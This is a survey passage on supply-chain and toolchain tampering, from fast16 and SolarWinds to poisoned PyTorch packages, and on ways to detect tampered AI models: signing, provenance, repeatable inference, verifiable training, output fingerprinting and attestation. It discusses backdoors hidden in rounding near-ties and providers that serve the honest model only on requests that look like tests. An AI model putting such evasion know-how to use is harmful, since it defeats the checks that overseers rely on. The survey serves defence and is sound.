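The evidence suggests that Iran was the target but does not prove it. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran, but David Albright, the physicist it quotes in support, says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Albright thinks Iran was the target because of the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers would have needed. He also says that academic publications show both programs were in use in Iran at the time.

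Sources disagree about whether Iran had a weapons programme to sabotage in 2005. A 2007 US intelligence assessment concluded that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, but Israeli and German agencies believed it resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations replacing physical tests, which would have made the simulations an attractive target.

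The main clue to who wrote fast16 is a line in a leaked file. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool included a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, to help them avoid interfering with other countries' operations. The advice on fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that fast16 belonged to the NSA or an ally, and Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely author. SentinelOne also found old-fashioned version labels in the code, which it associates with long-serving engineers on government or military projects. The labels are weaker evidence because civilian programmers used them too.

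There is no public record of a computer that fast16 infected or a project that it delayed. Somebody uploaded the only known sample to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site, in October 2017. The leaked list suggests that the malware had been in use, since operators would otherwise have had little reason to expect it on a target's computer. Its support for so many software builds also suggests this.

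Symantec noticed that the attackers seem to have written the rules for one older version of the software after those for a newer one. It suggests that the engineers saw strange results and went back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, this is the only known evidence of how the victims reacted. But this explanation holds only if the attackers stored the rules in the order they wrote them, and Symantec accepts that the users' reaction remains unclear.

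The companies and experts also differ on what the tampering would have achieved. SentinelOne warned that small, systematic errors could degrade real systems or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Albright doubts that the false figures would have reached real devices. He thinks the engineers would have blamed their own design and wasted time trying to fix something that worked. Symantec adds that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because the driver changed individual values without changing the values that depend on them. Such checks would be harder with a neural network, because no physical law specifies what its next word should be.

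SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Zero Day disagrees, because Stuxnet was already in development in 2005 and reached Iran in 2007. The five-year figure is right only if it is counted to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Fast16 stayed hidden for much longer than Stuxnet did. A SentinelOne researcher found the VirusTotal sample in 2019, but he and a colleague failed for years to work out its purpose, until they used AI to analyse it.

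### Four compromised compilers and build systems

Fast16 altered programs on the victims' own machines. In four better-documented cases, the tampering happened earlier, while developers were building software for other people. None of these four attacks changed a scientific calculation, but they show how far one altered tool can spread.

The Induc virus, discovered in 2009, infected Delphi, a programming language and its development tools. It altered a compiled library file that Delphi adds to new programs, so every program built on an infected computer carried the virus to other developers. The developers' source code stayed clean, as in Thompson's attack. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, the virus did nothing except spread.

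A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified Induc on 12 August 2009 and sent samples to antivirus companies. Securelist says Induc had been spreading for a year, although the oldest infected files it mentions date from November or December 2008. The day after Securelist's parent company, Kaspersky, added detection for Induc, it was among the 70 most common malicious programs in Kaspersky's data. Some criminals had accidentally infected their own bank-fraud software.

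The virus also undermined two common integrity checks. Some security companies keep lists of files known to be safe, and infected programs had got onto those lists. The messaging program QIP compared itself with a stored checksum each time it started. A checksum can only reveal changes made after it was computed, and QIP's developers had computed theirs from the infected version. As a result, QIP no longer worked properly after antivirus software removed the virus.

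In 2015, XcodeGhost spread through altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. Downloading the nearly 3 GB file from Apple's servers was often slow in China, so some developers got Xcode from a file-sharing service instead. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* calls it compiler malware. More exactly, the attacker had added a library file and changed a setting so that Xcode built the file into every app. The apps then sent details of users' phones to the attacker.

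Chinese developers discovered the XcodeGhost malware and disclosed it on the social network Weibo. Apple's review had let infected apps into its store, but when Palo Alto Networks checked the signature on the altered copies of Xcode, the extra files were listed immediately. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* counted more than 39 infected apps, including the messaging service WeChat. Two other groups reported 344 and 3,418, figures Palo Alto Networks had not verified. Apple removed infected apps and asked their developers to rebuild them with official tools.

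In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered source code during the build of Orion, the company's program for managing corporate and government networks. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the intruders had entered the company's development systems by September 2019 and shipped harmless test code to customers that October. By February 2020 they were adding a real backdoor. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how malware on a build server replaced one source file just before compilation and restored the original afterwards. Developers who read the source before or after the build would have seen nothing unusual.

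SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as an ordinary update. The security company FireEye disclosed the attack on 13 December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, soon after revealing that it had been hacked itself. As many as 18,000 customers may have received infected updates, according to Cybersecurity Help's *FireEye shares details on SolarWinds hacking techniques*, although the attackers are thought to have gone further into far fewer networks. Investigators suspect a group working for the Russian government.

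The XZ Utils backdoor came from inside the project. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools, and on several Linux distributions the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads the XZ Utils library. In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using a lot of processing power. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He had also seen unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. These clues led him to a backdoor in the library, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

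Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test data. The part that activated it was only in the project's released source archives. The malicious code also took effect only in certain kinds of build, which Freund thought was meant to hinder investigators. He concluded that the contributor who had added the files was either directly involved or, less likely, the victim of a severe break-in. Anthony Liguori replied the same day that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key. The backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release distributions, so Freund's discovery probably prevented much wider damage.

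An unexplained half-second delay would be a much weaker clue on a large AI system, where response times vary with the number of users, the length of each answer and how the server groups requests.

### Malicious packages in AI software

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package with the same name that contained the Triton compiler, and Python's installer chose the attacker's package instead. PyTorch warned everyone who had used this installer to install the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December to remove it. The stable releases were not affected.

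The package's code collected information about the computer, along with files that could include login keys, and sent them to the attacker. It did not alter any model's results, although the package had taken the place of a compiler. The PyTorch team then renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI.

In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two other widely used packages, LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning, under the packages' real names. LiteLLM lets a program call language models from many suppliers in the same way, and PyTorch Lightning organises the code for training a model. The malicious code in both packages stole credentials such as passwords and access keys. There is no public evidence that it changed a model's training or answers.

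These thefts still matter for model integrity because an intruder may later use a stolen key to change a company's training code, build system or stored models. That would require a second attack, which the company may prevent by replacing its keys quickly. The three incidents show that malicious code can reach machines that train and run models, but they are not recorded cases of sabotaged models.

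### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of deliberate interference with training is against an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern that August for maliciously interfering with the model training of a research project. It said the incident had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about 1.1 million US dollars.

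Social media reports claimed that the intern had damaged a training run on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. Posts also described in detail how the intern had supposedly altered code and disrupted colleagues' work, but ByteDance's public statement did not confirm these accounts. The statement is also only the company's side of a dispute with a former intern, and the lawsuit does not prove its accusations.

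The confirmed facts therefore show that insider interference is a practical concern, but not which layer the intern allegedly altered. It may have been ordinary training code, which is above the layers that Nvidia or a compiler developer supplies. The case also gives no evidence of a hidden backdoor, because ByteDance described only interference with training.

### What a valid signature proves

Software companies sign programs in the same way that manufacturers sign firmware. Suppose that malware on a company's build server alters the source code during compilation. The server produces a tampered binary, b′, and the company signs its hash without knowing about the change. When a customer checks the signature σ′ with the company's public key k, the result is

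Verify(k, H(b′), σ′) = true

This check also passes, as it did for SolarWinds' customers, because the company did sign b′. The calculation doesn't use the source code. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it, but it also covers anything that went wrong before then.

In the same way, a developer whose compiler corrupted a model's weights during training would sign the corrupted weights.

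A provenance record covers more of a file's history. For example, the build system signs a statement that it used source code with hash H(s) and a compiler with hash H(c) to produce a file with hash H(b). A customer can reject a file that came from the wrong repository or an unapproved build system.

A record of the tools used to build an app has to identify more than their version. Palo Alto Networks found that an infected music app was correctly labeled as built with Xcode 6.4, but the official and altered copies of Xcode were both version 6.4. A hash of the tools would have distinguished them.

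The record also has to come from a system that the attacker doesn't control. In the SolarWinds attack, a record from the compromised server could have listed the clean source code next to the hash of the backdoored program. Only an independent rebuild would have shown that the program was not built from that source alone. SolarWinds' *setting the new standard in secure software development* describes the company's form of this defence, which uses temporary build systems destroyed after each task, builds that always give the same output, and several builds in parallel. The parallel builds help only if an intruder cannot reach all of them in the same way.

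Provenance is also useful after someone discovers a problem. If a compiler version turns out to corrupt gradients, a developer with good records can find every model trained with it and test those models again.

### Signing models and checking them as they load

Model signing usually uses the same tools as software signing. Sigstore, a widely used system, ties each signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a public log. A developer who monitors the log can spot unauthorized signatures in their name. The signed statement lists the files it covers and their hashes.

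Hashing a large model takes time, however. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At the same rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take about four and a half hours. Few companies would accept that delay every time they loaded a model, so they might check it once and then trust the stored copy, which an insider could change later.

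The delay comes from the way a standard hash works. It divides a file into blocks B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and processes them in order:

dᵢ = h(dᵢ₋₁, Bᵢ)

Here h is a function that reduces its input to a short number. Each step depends on the previous step's result, so a GPU cannot split the steps among its thousands of small processors.

Sentry uses two other kinds of hash whose work a GPU can divide among its processors. One, a Merkle tree, hashes every block separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one is left. Eight results become four, then two, then one. Even a million blocks need only about 20 rounds, and the GPU can do much of the work in each round in parallel. Changing any block changes the final result.

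The other method, lattice hashing, adds the blocks' hashes together:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

The "mod q" keeps the total within a fixed range. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the GPU can add each result as soon as it is ready. Each block's hash includes the block's position so that an attacker can't rearrange the blocks unnoticed. If two datasets have no items in common, the hash of the combined dataset is the sum of their hashes, so a developer who adds new data doesn't have to hash the old data again.

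Gan and Ghodsi measured speedups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for datasets, compared with their method for ordinary processors. Sentry checks a model or dataset as it enters the GPU's memory. This closes the gap between checking a file on disk and loading it, and also works when data travels from storage to the GPU without passing through the main processor. Sentry can also hash each layer of a model separately, so an auditor could confirm that fine-tuning meant to change only the last few layers left the others unchanged.

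Sentry is designed to catch changes to a model or dataset at any point before it loads, whether on a sharing site, on the way to the user or on the user's disk. It assumes that signers and verifiers use secure systems. It would not detect a backdoor that a compiler adds to the program, or a change to the weights in memory after the check. The check also runs on the GPU, so its result depends on the same driver and firmware as the model. Sentry copies the provider's private key to the GPU to sign a model, so the provider should sign only on a GPU that no untrusted program shares.

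Gan and Ghodsi cite the ByteDance incident as an attack that was possible because nobody verified the models and datasets, a claim that goes further than the confirmed facts. Checking signatures at each load could have revealed a change to a stored model or dataset, but probably not if the intern had altered the training code or had permission to sign new files.

### Which checks would have helped?

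Pinning is a simpler precaution. A project records the exact version of every package it depends on, preferably with the package's hash, and the installer refuses anything else. This protects against substitution, but not if the pinned version is already malicious. Pinned packages also miss security fixes until someone updates them.

| Case | Signature | Pinned hash | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
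| fast16 | No help: program files were genuine | No help | No help |
| Induc | No help for users: developers would have signed infected programs | Could have exposed Delphi's altered library | Could have exposed the altered library if it listed the library's hash |
| XcodeGhost | Effective if developers had checked Xcode | Effective for Xcode | Effective if it listed Xcode's hash |
| SolarWinds | No help | Only delayed infection until the next update | Needed a separate, clean build |
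| XZ Utils | No help: the attacker could sign | Only delayed infection until the next update | Could have shown that the archive did not match the repository |
| torchtriton | Effective if the installer had required PyTorch's signature | Effective | Effective if the installer had required PyTorch's build system |
| LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning | Depends on whether the attackers could sign as the project | Effective for users pinned to older versions | Could have exposed releases from outside the normal build |
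| ByteDance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For the AI packages, pinning was the most practical defence, because users could apply it without waiting for the project to publish signatures or build records. It suited torchtriton least, because people install nightly builds to get the newest version every day. These users could still have recorded the hash of each dependency that PyTorch supplied, but that would have taken more work.

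XcodeGhost is the clearest case of people not using a check that worked, since verifying Xcode's signature would have revealed the extra files on the first day. In the XZ case, comparing the release archive with the repository would have shown an unexplained difference. Rebuilding from that archive would not have exposed the malicious code, because the archive already contained it.

Fast16 is the hardest case in the table because every check listed there applies to the simulation program, which was genuine. Symantec recommends that organisations list the drivers on their machines and investigate any that are unsigned or unfamiliar. Doing so could have revealed fast16's driver, which was an extra file on the disk. If an attacker had hidden the same change in a driver the owner expected to find, the owner would have needed to verify that driver's origin or compare the program's results with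 those from an independent system.

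## Detecting tampering by repeating the computation

Repeating a computation checks its output, whereas signatures, hashes and provenance records cover the files that go into it. The checker repeats a step that the suspect system has performed, using the same inputs on a system the attacker does not control, and compares the results. The step can be one matrix multiplication, one update of a model's weights or one complete answer. The checker does not need to know which layer the attacker altered or how.

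### Exact equality or a tolerance

The strictest rule accepts the suspect result y only if it matches the checker's result y′ bit for bit, so any change an attacker makes to y is detected. But ordinary rounding differences then cause false alarms, unless both systems do their arithmetic in exactly the same way.

The alternative is a tolerance. A common form accepts y if

|y − y′| ≤ a + r|y|

where a is a fixed allowance and r is an allowance that grows with the size of the number. A tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also admits a deliberate change of the same size. How much this matters depends on what such small differences do to a model.

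Developers face the same choice when they replace a GPU kernel with a faster version, often one written by an AI system. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for these kernels, sets both a and r to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. Its designers had little evidence about how these values would affect a complete model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this effect in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*.

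The team took 1,160 published kernels that had passed the KernelBench test and put them into 13 open models, including language models, image classifiers and speech recognisers. In each of 2,739 trials, they replaced the kernel for one kind of operation, left everything else unchanged and compared the model's answers with its original answers.

At least one answer changed in 55% of the trials, and at least one correct answer became wrong in 42%. In the median trial, only 0.07% of answers changed, and in 94.7% of trials accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. In trials where few answers changed, nearly all the changes were on inputs for which the model's top two options were almost tied, as one would expect from rounding.

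In 11 trials, though, accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points. The largest drop was for Gemma-4-E4B, a small language model from Google, which fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. In two similar trials on the same model and test, 840 of the 1,000 questions produced at least one score that was infinite or not a number. Such scores would fail at any tolerance, so the kernels must have passed because the test inputs did not trigger the fault, and a tighter threshold would not have helped. The image classifier ConvNeXT lost about 52 points with two of the three kernels for one operation and none with the third, although all three computed the same sums and differed mainly in how they divided the work among the GPU's threads.

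Wang and colleagues also added a controlled amount of random noise to the original kernels' output. The same amount changed 73.6% of one model's answers when added after a normalisation step, but none when added at the final layer. Yet half of the real replacement kernels for that final layer lowered the same model's accuracy by more than one point. A layer that tolerates random noise can therefore still be sensitive to a real kernel's errors, which may follow a pattern.

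Nobody designed these kernels to do harm, so the study shows how much accidental damage a tolerance test can let through. It does not establish an upper limit on the damage a deliberate change could do. The study covered a single type of GPU and did not identify a threshold that is safe for every model.

*TAO* (2025) describes a scheme that gives each operation in a model its own tolerance, based on either the theoretical rounding error or differences measured between honest machines. This still leaves an attacker some room to tamper undetected, but less than a single generous tolerance for all operations would.

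### Making results repeatable

The checker could demand exact equality if two honest systems always gave identical results, but they usually don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explained why. It found that the operations a language model uses to generate text hardly ever depend on the order in which the GPU's parallel processors finish. That order can change from run to run, and many engineers had blamed it for the differing results. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, it got the same bits every time.

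The main cause was the changing batch size, because GPU kernels split their sums differently for small and large batches of requests. In one demonstration, the laboratory multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The terms in the sums reached about a million and largely cancelled out. Users cannot control how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to them.

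The laboratory asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with settings that should always have produced the same text. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests there are. To combine 1,000 stored entries from earlier in a conversation, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 when the GPU is quiet and a different number of groups when it is busy. The laboratory's version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 entries in the last group. With batch-invariant kernels throughout, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

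The repeatable software was slower. A test job took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. Matrix multiplication alone was about 20% slower than with cuBLAS. The guarantee holds only for one type of GPU and one version of the software.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a major open-source program for serving language models, the same month. Its main rival, vLLM, has since added one, and according to *Vosti* (2026), DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model. Repeatability is also useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has just generated, because small numerical differences between the generating and training software can make the training collapse.

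The existing modes are not fully repeatable. *Vosti* tested vLLM's and SGLang's modes while varying the batch size, how the server divided a long prompt into pieces, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Both still gave mismatched results. A checker who relied on either would sometimes see a mismatch without any tampering, and should record these conditions as well as the prompt.

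Several 2026 projects aim to reduce the cost:

| System | Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Fixed order of addition in every kernel | More than twice the latency, according to *BlockLock* (2026) |
| *BlockLock* | Ordinary kernels, with batches of a fixed shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
| Detent | Fixes only the settings that depend on the batch | 4% to 17% more latency per token |

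*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the built-in repeatable modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency, so its improvement on them is large. *CoRun* (2026) takes an approach similar to BlockLock's and raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text normally, recomputes it under fixed conditions and goes back to correct any token that differs. All these figures come from the developers' own tests, but they all indicate that repeatability no longer has to double the cost of serving a model.

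Matching results across different chips is harder. The service described in *EigenAI* (2026) relies on exact recomputation, so it requires a single GPU architecture. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues instead reproduced a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. They fed chosen numbers to Nvidia's tensor cores and worked out from the answers how the circuits group, shift and truncate their sums. Ampere-generation circuits, for example, add 16 products in two stages, while Hopper circuits add all 16 at once. Their simulator matched the GPU bit for bit in all 100,000 random tests on small matrices.

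An auditor could use such a simulator to check an Nvidia GPU without owning one. The simulator is slow, but an auditor needs to repeat a given calculation only once. The team has not yet built it into a complete model, and tested it on GPU kernels they wrote themselves. To check a closed library such as cuBLAS, the auditor would also need to know how the library divides a large multiplication into small ones.

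### Finding the first wrong step in a training run

Training is harder to check than inference, because a single rounding difference between two honest runs can change all the later weights. An auditor who repeats the run and gets different weights therefore learns very little about whether anyone tampered with the original. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to keep two runs on different GPUs identical.

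The company that trains the model calculates in 64 bits and rounds each intermediate result to 32, which removes most differences between GPUs. Occasionally a result falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the company's GPU rounds it one way while the auditor's rounds it the other. In rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 but 2.5001 becomes 3. The company therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice whenever their own result is close to the halfway point.

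An audit then goes as follows:

1. The trainer saves a hash of the weights at regular intervals and combines the hashes into a single value with a Merkle tree.
2. The auditor repeats the training with the same data, settings and random numbers, follows the rounding log and builds a tree of their own.
3. If the two final values match, the runs were identical at every saved point.
4. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first interval in which the runs diverged.

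Each comparison halves the range, so about 20 comparisons are enough to search a million saved points. A judge who trusts neither side can repeat just the computation in the disputed interval.

The method gave identical weights across three types of Nvidia GPU for both the image classifier ResNet-50 and GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 was about 20 MB per step, or 2 TB for a run of 100,000 steps, and the auditor needed only a tiny fraction of it. Both models are very small by current standards, and the team left training across many machines for later work.

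Srivastava and colleagues assume that at least one auditor is honest. They conclude that a trainer who falsified the rounding log could choose between only a few slightly different models, all trained on the agreed data. They think this is unlikely to be enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, but leave the question open.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) reduces the judge's work further. A client gives the same training job to two companies. If they return different models, a judge with little computing power settles the dispute in two phases. In the first phase, the judge compares hashes of the saved weights to find the interval where the runs diverged. The companies then rerun that interval with more frequent saves, and the process repeats until only one training step is in dispute. With 20 saves at each level, each company repeats less than 6% of the run.

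In the second phase, both companies list every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists disagree. If both companies report the same inputs but different outputs, the referee repeats that one operation to see who was wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The result is especially useful to a defender worried about the layers below the model, because a wrong matrix multiplication with correct inputs points to the software or hardware that performed it, not to the training data.

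Verde needs bit-identical results from honest companies, so the team wrote a library, RepOps, that always adds numbers in a fixed order. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters on an A100, RepOps increased inference time by 58% and training time by 67%. On an older T4 GPU, training took almost five times as long. RepOps handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, which rules out most large training runs.

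The client pays for the job at least twice, but this is still far cheaper than the main alternative, a cryptographic proof, which can show that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it. Arun and colleagues put the cost of producing such a proof at 10,000 or more times that of the computation.

### Checking a model's answers

A checker can usually repeat inference faster than the original run. A language model generates its tokens one after another, but a checker who already has the finished text can process all of it at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU often handles text three to five times as fast this way.

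*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Rounding affects small numbers much more than large ones, so for every 32 tokens the provider records only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, packed into 258 bytes. Later, the checker runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, or if the remaining digits are too far apart on average.

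In the tests, honest runs with different GPUs and software never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden change to the prompt caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125. The method produced no false positives or false negatives and added 0.26 milliseconds per token. It had more difficulty distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues expect it to have trouble detecting slight changes to a model's weights. The fingerprint shows that the text and the internal values belong together, but not that the model chose the text, so it would miss tampering with the software that picks each token.

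DiFR covers that last step. The random numbers that help to pick each token come from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the team's tests they did so more than 98% of the time. For each token the checker computes

d = z(v) − z(c)

where z is a token's score after adding the random numbers, v is the token the checker would have picked, and c is the one the provider returned. If they are the same token, d is zero. If rounding tipped a near-tie, d is tiny. A large d means that the provider's choice is hard to explain by rounding.

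One token is weak evidence, so the checker averages d over many. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the correct model from a version compressed to 4 bits. A variant that compares internal values, as TOPLOC does, needed only two tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug somewhat like Anthropic's, which ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top few. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method detected the bug with a modest number of tokens. On a larger Qwen model, the basic version failed to detect the mildest form of the bug when the honest comparison runs came from several types of GPU, because those runs already differed so much from one another.

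Both methods require the weights and a trusted copy of the software. Outsiders can therefore check a company that serves an open model, but only the provider or an auditor it trusts can check a closed one. Providers have their own reasons to run these checks. Running them continuously might have exposed Anthropic's compiler bug sooner than user complaints did.

These detection rates are for changes that affect most or all of a model's output, such as compression or a different prompt. They do not apply to a backdoor that is inactive in almost every answer. A backdoor that exploits rounding is especially hard to detect because its wrong answer comes from a near-tie. The checker may get a different answer and still record a d close to zero.

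### How many steps to check

Repeating everything doubles the cost of training, so checkers often test a random sample. If an attacker alters a fraction f of the steps, and every altered step would fail the comparison, the chance that n randomly chosen steps include at least one altered step is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Steps altered | Steps checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
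| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching at least one altered step takes about 3/f random checks, where f is the fraction of steps altered. This assumes the attacker cannot predict which steps the checker will choose, so the checker should choose them after the work is finished. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only for requests that look like tests.

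These figures also depend on the tolerance. If it is wide enough to let half of the altered steps pass, the chance of detection in the first row falls from 95% to about 78%. A tolerance so narrow that one honest step in a thousand fails would produce about 3,000 false alarms in the last row's three million checks, alongside about three real ones, and someone would have to investigate them all. Searching for rare tampering is therefore practical only if honest steps almost never fail, which is the strongest security argument for repeatable computation.

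A backdoor with a rare trigger is at best the case in the second row of the table. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 300 real requests will almost certainly miss it. Invented test questions are even less likely to contain a trigger as unusual as ImpNet's.

Replaying real requests has a big advantage over ordinary testing because the checker never has to guess the trigger. If an attacker has used the backdoor and the provider has kept the request, repeating it on a clean system should give a different answer. A provider could therefore recheck every answer in areas where an error would do serious harm, and sample the rest. With the speed advantage that Karvonen's team describes, this might take between a fifth and a third of the computing time used to generate those answers.

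Sampling works poorly for training if the attacker needs to alter only a few steps, because the sample may miss them and the damage stays in the weights. Repeating the whole run and comparing hashes would reveal even a single altered step, but few developers could afford to do this for their largest models.

### When both systems are wrong

The comparison shows only whether two systems agree. Suppose that a tampered library returns y + e instead of the correct result y. If the suspect machine and the checking machine both use that library, the checker computes

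(y + e) − (y + e) = 0

and reports a perfect match. More samples or a tighter tolerance would not help. The malware fast16 relied on the same effect when it spread to the other computers in a facility. Arun and colleagues acknowledge the problem for Verde, whose guarantee requires at least one honest company. They warn that companies might collude or suffer related faults, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre.

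Tampering can also distort the tolerance a checker uses. DiFR sets its tolerance by measuring how much honest systems differ. If those systems already had the tampered library, the tolerance would include the library's errors as normal variation.

Unfortunately, the easiest way to get bit-identical results is to make the two systems as alike as possible, with the same GPU, the same libraries and the same compiler version. This removes false alarms, but it also makes shared faults much more likely. The checker has to decide which layers to vary:

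| Where the second run takes place | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another GPU in the same cluster | A defective chip | Tampered software that every machine uses |
| Another company's machines with the same software | Tampering at one company | Tampering by the supplier of the software or chips |
| A different maker's chips and libraries | Tampering by one supplier | Changes small enough to pass as rounding |
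| A processor that reproduces the GPU's rounding with independent code | Tampering by the GPU's supplier, including small changes | Faults in the model file or in other code that both runs share |

The last row would combine the advantages of both, but so far Hawkeye has achieved this only for matrix multiplication. RepOps suggests another route because it fixes the order of every addition. Two teams could in principle write separate libraries that follow the same order, run them on different chips and still expect identical bits. This is similar to Wheeler's use of a second, unrelated compiler, and it has the same weakness, because independent programmers sometimes make the same mistake.

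Until such tools cover complete models, a cautious developer could combine two of the approaches in the table. Frequent exact comparisons between similar machines would catch faulty chips and local tampering, and occasional comparisons with a very different system, within a tolerance, would catch larger changes by a supplier. If another company runs the second system, the developer also has to confirm that the company uses the promised hardware and software, which matching results cannot show.

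## Attestation of machines and GPU code

Attestation lets a developer check which software a remote machine is running, which they could not determine from matching results. A verifier on another machine compares a statement signed by the hardware with approved values before sending the machine a model or any data.

### Measuring a machine as it starts

Secure Boot stops a machine from running a component with a bad signature. Measured boot keeps a record instead. Before each component starts, the previous one computes its hash, called a measurement, and passes it to a protected register in the hardware. Software cannot write a value of its own choice to this register. It can only have the hardware combine a new measurement m with the old value:

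r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values together. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the machine loads its system firmware, bootloader and operating-system kernel, with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃. The register then takes three values in turn:

r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂)

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃)

If someone alters the bootloader, m₂ changes, and so do r₂ and r₃. The altered bootloader could pass on a false m₃, but the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's true measurement, so no practical choice of m₃ would bring the register back to the approved value. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the final value.

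A remote check then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the machine a random number.
2. The hardware signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that other software is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates that link the key to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The verifier compares the register's value with the approved one.

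The random number prevents the machine from reusing a statement it signed before someone tampered with the machine. Like Secure Boot, attestation depends on a root of trust, which takes the first measurement.

### What the CPU and the GPU attest

Nvidia's confidential computing requires attestation of both the CPU and the GPU, because a customer's program runs on both. On the CPU, the program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the server's operator from reading it. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

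| | CPU's statement | GPU's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The software in the virtual machine at launch | The GPU, its firmware and its settings |
| Who certifies the signing key | Intel or AMD | Nvidia |
| Who usually sets the approved values | The customer, or whoever built the virtual machine | Nvidia |
| What it leaves out | Files loaded later, unless the virtual machine measures them too | GPU kernels and the model's weights |

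PyTorch, cuBLAS and the model compiler are files inside the virtual machine, so only the CPU's attestation can cover them. It does so if the customer has set up the machine to start from a measured disk image that contains all its software, because a changed copy of cuBLAS will then change the measurement. The launch measurement does not cover packages that the machine downloads after it starts.

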